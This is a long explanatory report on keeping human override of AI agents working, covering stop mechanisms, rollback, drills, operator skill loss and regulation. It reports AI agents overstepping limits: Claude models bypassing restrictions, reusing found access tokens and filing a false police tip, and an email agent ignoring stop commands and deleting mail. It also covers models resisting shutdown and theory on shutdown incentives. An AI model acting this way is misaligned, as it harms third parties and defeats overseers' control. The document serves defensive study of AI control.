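How quickly a pause helps depends on the length of the work in progress. The airline's conversations last about ten minutes, so the harm fades soon after a pause. A coding agent halfway through a day-long task could go on doing damage for hours.

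A block on one kind of action has to cover every route to the same result. If the rebooking tool also cancels the old booking, an agent blocked only from the cancellation tool can still cancel bookings by rebooking. The second check in Podala Narasimha's design runs inside the cluster, so it still works if the agent gets past the gateway with a stolen access token.

Pinning an earlier version also requires blocking the improvement loop from reinstalling the edit. Conversations that began under the edited prompt may keep using it until they end, so the airline might need to close them.

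Handing control to people works only if enough staff are available. If the airline had 1,000 conversations a day and each took ten minutes, it would need 167 hours of staff time a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. With three people on duty, it could hand over cancellations but not the whole service.

Revoking credentials can stop background jobs and copies of the agent that the operator has lost track of, provided they use the same credentials. If the agent shares an account with the airline's website, revoking that account also takes down the website. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate identity for each agent and short-lived access tokens. Some systems accept a token until it expires, so an agent with a 15-minute token could keep working for up to 15 minutes after revocation, and one with a permanent key could continue until someone finds and replaces the key.

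Many hosting systems, including Kubernetes, automatically restart a program that stops, so the operator has to shut down an AI system by setting the hosting system to run no copies of it.

### Detect, decide, act, confirm

An override has four steps. Someone or something detects the harm, a person or a rule decides to intervene, the intervention takes effect, and someone confirms that the harm has stopped. The total harm is roughly

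H = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_act + t_confirm),

where r is the harm done per hour and each t is a delay in hours. The last delay counts only if the first attempt fails, since harm that has already stopped does not grow while someone checks.

Suppose the airline's agent wrongly cancels 12 bookings an hour at a cost of $250 each, so r is $3,000 an hour. Complaints take 60 minutes to reach a supervisor, who spends 20 minutes deciding to block cancellations and 5 minutes doing it. In those 85 minutes the agent cancels 17 bookings, which costs $4,250. If the block misses the rebooking tool and staff need another 35 minutes to notice and fix that, the total rises to 24 bookings and $6,000.

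A faster stop button would barely help here. Cutting the time it takes to stop the system from five minutes to one would save about one booking, while halving the detection time would save six.

The time spent deciding is often the easiest to cut, because a supervisor can stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. Stopping on suspicion is worthwhile if

p × r × t > C,

where p is the probability that the fault is real, t is the time needed to find out, and C is the cost of stopping the agent for that long. If the investigation takes half an hour and blocking cancellations meanwhile costs $100 in staff time, the supervisor should block them whenever the probability of a real fault exceeds about 7% (100 / 1,500). A full shutdown costing $1,200 would need a probability of 80%. Having a mild option therefore lets people act on much weaker evidence.

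Operators can also set the conditions for stopping a system in advance. A circuit breaker is a program that stops a system automatically when some measurement crosses a limit, such as 40 cancellations in an hour. Podala Narasimha recommends circuit breakers and spending caps, partly because an agent that repairs systems can get stuck restarting the same service. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop for its own tests. When a classifier detects a model aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The whole process takes almost no time, but it works only if the classifier recognises the behaviour, and every false alarm ends a legitimate task.

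### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it could not stop its own trading software quickly. The software contained no AI, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) documented the failure in unusual detail in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

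Knight sent orders to the market through a router, a program on eight servers that split each customer's order into smaller ones. Knight was updating the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and no second person checked. All eight still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. Knight had also moved the counter that the old function used to determine when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

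When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but the programme that used it did not start until 1 August, so the staged release was unlikely to expose the fault.

Knight could have detected the problem before losing any money. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

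Knight took too long to stop the router because it had no procedure for halting it and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too. In effect, Knight had carried out a rollback, but the older code was no longer safe with the orders it was receiving. An operator who pins an agent to an earlier prompt runs a similar risk if the tools have changed since then.

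The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. This is a rough estimate, because the losses probably did not build up evenly and the final figure depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions.

An automatic limit could have stopped the router much sooner. The account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within about a second. But a limit that low might have caused false alarms, because the account also held positions from other sources. Still, Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had an automatic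 shutdown for certain strategies.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). The SEC also criticised how Knight had responded to an earlier fault. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data for live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### A false police tip

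Detection can take much longer when nothing visibly breaks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web-fetching tool.

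In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions barred logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions".

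According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

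The rate-and-delay formula fits this case only loosely because the harm came from a single tip rather than a steady flow. The delay still mattered, because a false tip can mislead investigators until someone withdraws it, and the test process could have submitted more false information before Anthropic shut it down. The police department's safeguards, rather than Anthropic's, limited the harm.

After finding the tip, Anthropic stopped the process and added a validation step for future tests. It then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures reliably caught such behaviour. To block access more narrowly, Anthropic would have had to know which other evaluations might produce such behaviour, and the late discovery gave it little reason to trust its monitoring to identify them. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic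 moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others because tests could no longer use the live web.

Anthropic also built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them, though new cases could still get past them.

Anthropic describes most of the actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This matters for the design of overrides because a persistent agent may also try to work around a block. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. Revoking the agent's own credentials would not have disabled those tokens, so an operator may need to cut the agent's network access as well.

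### Stop commands in the conversation

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting her inbox anyway. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's limit.

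Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it continued. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, the computer it was running on, "like I was defusing a bomb". Ending the program there stopped the agent. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete them.

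A stop command sent through the conversation is unreliable. The model receives it as ordinary text and may not follow it. The command may also arrive late, because many harnesses deliver new messages only between steps. If the agent has started a script that deletes 500 emails, the script can finish before the model reads the command. Compaction can later remove the command from the conversation, and other programs or agents that the first agent started may never receive it.

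A stop enforced outside the agent avoids these problems because it acts on the program, the tool or the credentials. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, some agents went ahead after a notice that the owner had withdrawn approval, but none got past a check in the service itself.

The person on duty has to be able to reach the outside stop. Yue's phone gave her access to the conversation but not to the program. At the airline, a supervisor working from home should be able to block the cancellation tool without going through the agent or the computer that hosts it.

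Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. If the stop comes after the agent has cancelled a passenger's booking but before it has made the new one, the passenger has no seat. The airline should enforce the block first and then notify the agent, so that the agent can list its unfinished tasks for staff. The block stays in force even if the agent ignores the message.

### What a rollback leaves behind

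Once the agent has stopped, the airline can restore its earlier prompt, but it still has to deal with the refunds already paid and the messages already sent. Wang and Qi found that their edits altered 17% of task outcomes before any rollback, and they recommend tracking real side effects at the point where the agent calls its tools. For the airline, that means recording every refund, cancellation and email along with the prompt version in use, so that staff can find everything the faulty version did.

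| What the agent did | Possible repair | Why the repair may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a booking | Reinstate it | Someone else may have the seat |
| Paid a refund | Ask for the money back | The passenger may refuse |
| Sent wrong information | Send a correction | The passenger may already have acted on it |
| Disclosed personal details | Tell the person affected | The recipient still has the details |
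| Saved a bad note to memory | Delete the note | Later notes may repeat its error |

Repairs can also cause new errors. If the airline automatically reinstated all 17 cancelled bookings, passengers who had since bought another ticket would end up with two. Staff would need to check each case, which is another reason to keep the number of cancellations small.

Harm can quickly spread to systems the operator does not control. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A software package from one incident was online for only about an hour but ran on 15 real systems in that time. Taking the package down prevented further downloads but could not undo what it had done on those machines.

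Delaying actions can make more of them reversible. If the airline holds every refund for two hours before paying it, an override that takes effect 85 minutes after the first wrong refund will catch all the wrong refunds. However, every passenger with a legitimate refund also waits two hours. That delay is easy to accept for payments and routine emails, but not for a message telling a passenger at the airport which gate to go to.

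### Systems that accept being stopped

An agent is easier to stop if it has no incentive to resist. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers had worked on the theory of this problem for years before those tests.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In its example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. These interruptions reduce the reward for outdoor work, so the robot may learn to stay inside even on dry days. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it.

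Whether an agent meets this condition can depend on a small detail of the learning rule. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus a discounted value for the next step:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action the agent actually takes)

The discount γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Sarsa's estimate uses the agent's next action, which may be one that a person forced on it, so the interruption affects the estimate. Q-learning uses the best available action whether or not the agent took it, so the interruption does not affect the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, including that the agent still explores enough. They also proved that a modified version of Sarsa can be safely interruptible.

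Most agents that rewrite their own prompts do not learn in this way, but their improvement loops could develop the same bias. If the airline's loop counts every handover to staff as a failed task, it will favour edits that avoid handovers, perhaps by making the agent sound more certain than it should. The airline could leave interrupted conversations out of the success score and review them separately as evidence of what went wrong.

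*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and does not deceive or manipulate them. The agent also repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault. When it modifies itself or builds new systems, it preserves its developers' ability to correct it.

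Soares and colleagues examined a proposal to make an agent indifferent to shutdown by compensating it. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0, so it would gain 10 by preventing a shutdown. If its designers add 10 to the value of shutting down, it gains nothing by preventing one. But such an agent has no reason to keep its off switch working. If maintaining the switch took even a little effort, the agent would gain by editing it out. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements. Until someone finds one, an operator should keep the stop mechanism among the parts that a self-modifying agent cannot edit.

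*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that is uncertain about what people want. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If the person stops the agent, that decision is useful information, because it suggests the action was bad.

Suppose an action has a 70% chance of a gain of 10 and a 30% chance of a loss of 20. The agent cannot tell which outcome will occur, but the person can.

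| Choice | If the action is good (70%) | If the action is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 10 | −20 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who is always right | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Deferring is worth the most because the person prevents the loss. If the person instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

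7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e.

This falls below 1, the value of acting immediately, only when e exceeds 6/13, or about 46%. Deferring is therefore better even when the person is fairly unreliable.

Real reviewers err mostly by approving far too many actions. If a reviewer stops a share c of bad actions and wrongly stops a share s of good ones, deferring is worth 1 + 6c − 7s. A reviewer who approves everything has c = 0 and s = 0, so deferring is worth the same as acting alone. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, deferring is still better as long as the reviewer wrongly stops fewer than about 12% of good ones. The calculation ignores the time a review takes, which would lower that limit.

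The incentive to defer also depends on the agent's uncertainty. Suppose an agent is sure an action is worth 10, and the human would wrongly block it with probability e. The agent expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from deferring, so any chance of human error makes acting look better. The agent may still be wrong about the action's worth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that mistakes in how programmers specify an agent's possible goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued for designs in which obedience depends on one small, verified component working correctly, rather than on the agent's whole model of human values.

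## Keeping override working as more is automated

An override can stop working without anyone removing it. Suppose the airline builds a control that blocks its agent's cancellation tool, tests it on launch day and then doesn't need it for a year. During that year, the improvement loop adds a skill that cancels bookings through another tool, the control's access key expires, and the supervisor who knew the procedure changes jobs. The airline may discover these problems only when the agent starts cancelling the wrong bookings.

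### A stop that breaks unnoticed

People discover that the cancellation tool is broken the next time they cancel something, but they don't discover a fault in the control that blocks the tool until they use or test that control. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for storage tanks and oil wells have the same problem. They estimate its size with a standard formula for the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety function does not work when somebody needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the formula in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*.

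Let λ be the number of failures a year and τ the time between tests in years. If the control worked at its last test, the probability that it has since broken is 1 − e^(−λt) after a time t, which is close to λt when λt is small. It rises from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next one, so the average is

PFD ≈ λτ / 2.

At 0.1 failures a year, annual testing gives 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. Monthly testing gives 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4%.

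The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and stay hidden until a test, that every test finds any fault present, and that repair is quick and fully restores the control. It also assumes that an emergency is equally likely at any point between tests. Several of these assumptions are doubtful for an AI agent.

Software controls tend to break when something around them changes, rather than at a constant rate. If the airline's loop edits the agent once a week, 0.1 failures a year means each edit has about a one in 520 chance of breaking the control. The airline should test the control after each change to the agent's tools, skills or permissions, as well as on fixed dates.

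Tests also miss faults. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption of perfect tests overly optimistic for many applications, partly because a realistic test can be dangerous. A longer formula, in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, allows for this:

PFD ≈ cλτ / 2 + (1 − c)λL / 2,

where c is the share of faults a test can find and L is how long the control stays in service. Suppose the airline's monthly test consists of pressing the button and checking that the screen shows "blocked". If this finds 70% of faults and the control stays in service for five years, the result is about 8%, worse than a complete test once a year. A complete test would try to cancel a dummy booking through every tool that might be able to do it.

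The rate of 0.1 failures a year is only an illustration, and an operator would struggle to measure its own rate. At 0.1, a monthly test would pass about 120 times on average before the first failure. A company with 25 similar controls would see two or three failures a year and could learn from them much sooner.

### When the stop depends on what it should stop

A second control adds less protection if the same fault can disable both. An expired login service, for example, could lock staff out of both controls. If two controls fail independently at the same rate and the airline tests both once a year, the chance that neither works is (λτ)² / 3, or about 0.3%. If one failure in ten disables both at once, the chance rises to about 0.8%, mostly because of the shared failures.

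On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost its normal and backup routes into its own systems at the same time, in an outage that did not involve an AI agent (Facebook, 2021). During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of the network linking its data centres disconnected all of them. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into network addresses, stop advertising their location if they cannot reach a data centre. That is sensible when one site has a fault, but with the whole backbone down, the servers at every site did this at once. Nobody could find them, even though they were still running.

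Facebook's engineers could not get in through the normal network or the separate emergency network, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the tools they used to investigate outages. The company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down and the equipment was deliberately hard to modify. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

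The airline could have the same weakness on a smaller scale. The supervisor's block button may need the company login, the office network and a control panel on the same servers as the agent. If staff rely on an AI assistant to diagnose the fault, and the assistant runs on the same supplier's model as the agent, a bad model update could affect both. The airline can find these dependencies by switching them off one at a time in a test copy of the system and checking whether the block button still works.

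An independent way in for staff also gives attackers another way in. Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth slower recovery from a rare event. The risk is smaller with a stop control, because the airline can issue emergency credentials that only allow stopping the agent. A thief could use them to cause an outage, but not to edit the prompt or issue refunds.

### Operators out of practice

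Even a perfect stop control needs somebody who knows when to use it and how to run the service afterwards. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes such people harder to find. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people, including the rare and difficult situations. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants, with some from aircraft.

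People who only watch a process lose the skill of running it. An experienced operator corrects a process with a few well-timed actions, but one who is out of practice tends to overcorrect and then can't easily tell whether the fault or the correction caused the resulting swings. Operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal running requires. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next operators would never acquire that knowledge. At the airline, a supervisor who spent years rebooking passengers will notice a strange cancellation sooner than one hired after the agent took over.

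Operators also need to know what has happened recently. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor woken at 3 a.m. has no time for this, and a self-modifying agent may have changed since the supervisor last looked at it. A short, automatically updated record of recent edits, open conversations and active exceptions would help, provided the agent does not write it.

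Watching more closely doesn't solve the problem, because Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. The job therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If the booking system starts to fail and the agent retries until each booking succeeds, passengers notice nothing until retries no longer work. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which for this agent means reporting its retries.

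Recent studies of skill loss have had mixed results. The best-known are from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths for the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed doctors in Norway before they had the software, while they used it and after they lost it.

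| Doctors | What they had to find | Detection before AI | Unaided detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Adenomas (growths that can become cancer) | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyps of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | Polyps of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The Polish fall is large enough to matter to patients, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists good reasons to doubt it. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The Norwegian trial found no significant change in either group after adjusting for differences between patients, but it was too small to settle the question. Within its margin of error, the experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen to about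 23% or risen to about 31%.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several experiments on learning, which suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new code library with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised people's unaided test scores, and that most of the gain lasted at least a week. In both studies, people who asked for explanations or stayed engaged did better than those who had the AI do the work. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

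*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. The same caution applies here, because weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. Making help easier to request did increase its use.

None of these studies tested people taking over from a failing AI agent, which requires diagnosing a fault under pressure. They still give operators reason to test their staff rather than ask how confident they feel. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites research suggesting that people may not notice their skills declining. It also warns that the effect on staffing could take years to appear, because junior developers who learn less now would not be expected to do senior work until the 2030s.

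### More agents for each person

Automation also tends to give each supervisor more agents. Suppose an agent needs help once every 40 working hours on average, and each case takes half an hour. With 10 agents, there is an 11% chance that another will need help before the supervisor finishes with the first. With 40 agents, the chance is 39%. If those 40 work twice as fast and need help twice as often, the chance rises to 62%.

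This assumes that agents fail independently, but one bad edit to a shared prompt can make every agent that uses it fail at once. A supervisor would take far too long to stop 40 agents one at a time, so the airline needs a single command that blocks a tool for all of them. It also needs to test that command on the whole group, because a command that stops one agent may miss another that a colleague added last week.

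Even a single agent leaves people less time to override it if it works faster. In the earlier example, staff took 85 minutes to stop the wrongful cancellations. If the agent had worked twice as fast, they would have had to stop it in about 42 minutes to keep the loss the same. For faults that can do serious damage within seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she recommended not building the process at all.

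### Exceptions that become the normal route

People can also weaken a control through exceptions that each seem reasonable. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and far more allowed a program such as Python, which can run almost anything.

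Claude Code's automatic mode ignores such broad rules but leaves them in the user's settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who wrote a rule to get through one busy afternoon could reactivate it months later without remembering it exists.

In the TechRadar opinion column *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks describes how small delegations "gradually build into something nobody explicitly signed off on". At the airline, an emergency exception might let staff install a prompt fix without the usual tests. If they use it twice in January and 15 times in June, the exception has become an ordinary way to release changes with fewer checks.

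Expiry dates prevent old permissions from accumulating, but they don't stop people from requesting new ones. The airline should look at why staff keep asking. If most requests are made because a test takes six hours, making the test faster would do more good than refusing the requests. Banning exceptions could encourage people to bypass the gate without leaving a record.

### Drills, manual work and a fallback

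A drill tests the control, the people and the procedure together. In a monthly exercise at the airline, someone could rig a copy of the agent to cancel dummy bookings whenever a test passenger asks about the price. The supervisor on duty has to notice the fault, block the tool, check that the agent can't cancel bookings another way and hand the open conversations to staff. Someone else records how long each step takes. To make later drills harder, the airline can start them at night, disable the usual login or leave out the engineer who knows the system best.

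For years, Facebook had run large drills, called "storms", in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These drills helped in the 2021 outage once engineers had restored the backbone. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, so switching everything on at once could have overloaded the systems, but staff had practised bringing the load back gradually. No drill had simulated losing the whole backbone, and Facebook was much less prepared for getting into the buildings than for the restart.

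Nobody can rehearse every fault, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also warned against making a live system fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The airline can avoid this by running drills only on test bookings and telling staff that drills happen, but not when.

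Regular manual work maintains skills that occasional drills cannot. Bainbridge suggested that operators take control briefly in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. If the airline gave staff a random 2% of its 1,000 daily conversations, they would handle 20 a day, which would take a little over three hours in total. The sample should include easy cases, because people who see only the agent's failures lose their sense of what normal work looks like. To stay in practice, a supervisor investigating a fault could also write down a first diagnosis before opening an AI-generated summary. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* recommends a similar first attempt before getting help.

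A fallback service lets the airline stop the agent without abandoning its passengers. It could be a plain web form for simple cancellations and a telephone line for urgent cases, with no connection to the agent's model, prompt or memory. Staffing is the main limit. Handling every conversation by hand would take 21 people, but if only one in seven is urgent, three people could handle those while the rest wait. The airline should also send some real passengers through the fallback every month, because an unused form, like an unused stop control, can break without anyone noticing.

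A fallback also makes stopping the agent less disruptive, which may allow an automatic stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and causes little disruption, and a good fallback can make that true of a customer-service agent.

### Whether people can keep pace

This maintenance takes staff time, while the systems that people supervise are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of that pace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

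Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was 1.9 on Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

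Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

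METR measured how fast models improve, not how well people can override them. Still, faster improvement probably means operators replace models more often, and each replacement can break a control or make a supervisor's experience out of date. In the formula for failure on demand, if the failure rate doubles, the time between tests must be halved to keep the same risk. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor.

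One response is to give routine approvals to automated reviewers so that people can concentrate on larger decisions. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports this, because the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. In one case Anthropic describes from its own work, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Nispel likewise argues that people should evaluate outcomes and boundaries instead of approving each action, though his company sells the kind of network equipment that such agents manage.

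The opposing argument, which follows from Bainbridge, is that approving actions keeps people familiar with what the agent does. Without that familiarity, they may not know what normal behavior looks like when they have to step in. For example, when Claude Code falls back to manual approval after repeated blocks, somebody who has not judged a command for weeks suddenly has to judge the most suspicious ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes Anthropic's concern that AI use could stunt the skills junior engineers need to validate AI-written code.

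The case for automated reviewers seems stronger for routine approvals, because clicking "approve" does not prepare anyone to diagnose a fault, block a tool or run the service by hand in an emergency. But the time saved helps only if the operator spends some of it on those skills. If a supervisor used to answer 100 prompts a day at 15 seconds each, automating them saves 25 minutes a day, or about two hours a week, which is enough for a monthly drill and some manual work every week. If the company instead gives the supervisor more agents to oversee, it has fewer practised people overseeing more automation. No experiment covered here compares the two choices.

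### What to track

An operator can spot much of this decay early by tracking a few figures for each agent. The warning signs below are suggestions for the airline, and a system that can do more harm would need stricter ones.

| Figure | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the first harmful action to the last, in an unannounced drill | Longer than 15 minutes, or rising |
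| Last successful full test | Date on which staff tried every route to a blocked action | Over a month ago, or before the latest change to tools |
| Stops that work without the usual systems | Repeat the test with the login, network or control panel off | Any single loss disables every stop |
| Exceptions per month | Count them, and divide by all changes | More than one change in ten |
| Expired exceptions still active | Compare the live permissions with the records | Any |
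| Agents per supervisor on duty | Use the quietest shift, when fewest staff are present | Two problems at once become common |
| Recent practice | Hours of manual work and date of last drill, for each supervisor | None in the past month |
| Fallback capacity | Urgent cases handled per hour in a live trial | Below the usual number of urgent cases |

The airline should measure the time to stop from when the harm begins, because measuring from when the supervisor presses the button leaves out the time taken to detect the harm, which is usually the longest delay. Software outside the agent should collect these figures. The airline should also compare its exception records with the changes that reached the live system, since a fall in recorded exceptions could mean that people have stopped recording them.

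A good record of drills can give false confidence. If the airline's stop works in all 12 monthly drills, its chance of failure could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. More frequent automated tests of the control would narrow that range, but they would not show whether the person on duty knows when to use it.

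## What laws and regulators require

Most of the controls described so far are voluntary for a company like the airline, but the law already requires versions of them in medicine, finance and a few other fields. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for software that people change. For a system that changes itself, the practical questions are when somebody must approve it again, who must be able to stop it, and what the operator must record.

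| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use AI for listed purposes, or in regulated products | Apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| US change plans for medical devices | Makers of devices that contain AI | In use; Congress authorised them in December 2022 |
| US market access rule | Brokers with direct access to an exchange | In force; adopted in 2010 |
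| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | In force since 2018 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

None of these rules would apply to the airline's agent while it only handles bookings. If the airline also used it to sort job applications, the agent would become a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

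### When a change needs a new assessment in the EU

The European Commission's *AI Act* gives other examples of high-risk uses, including scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in robotic surgery. Before selling such a system, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed purposes the provider does this assessment itself, so "approval" often means a company has checked its own work and documented the result.

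The requirements for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed that date to December 2027 and set August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

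Once the rules apply, a "substantial modification" will require a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose it was assessed for.

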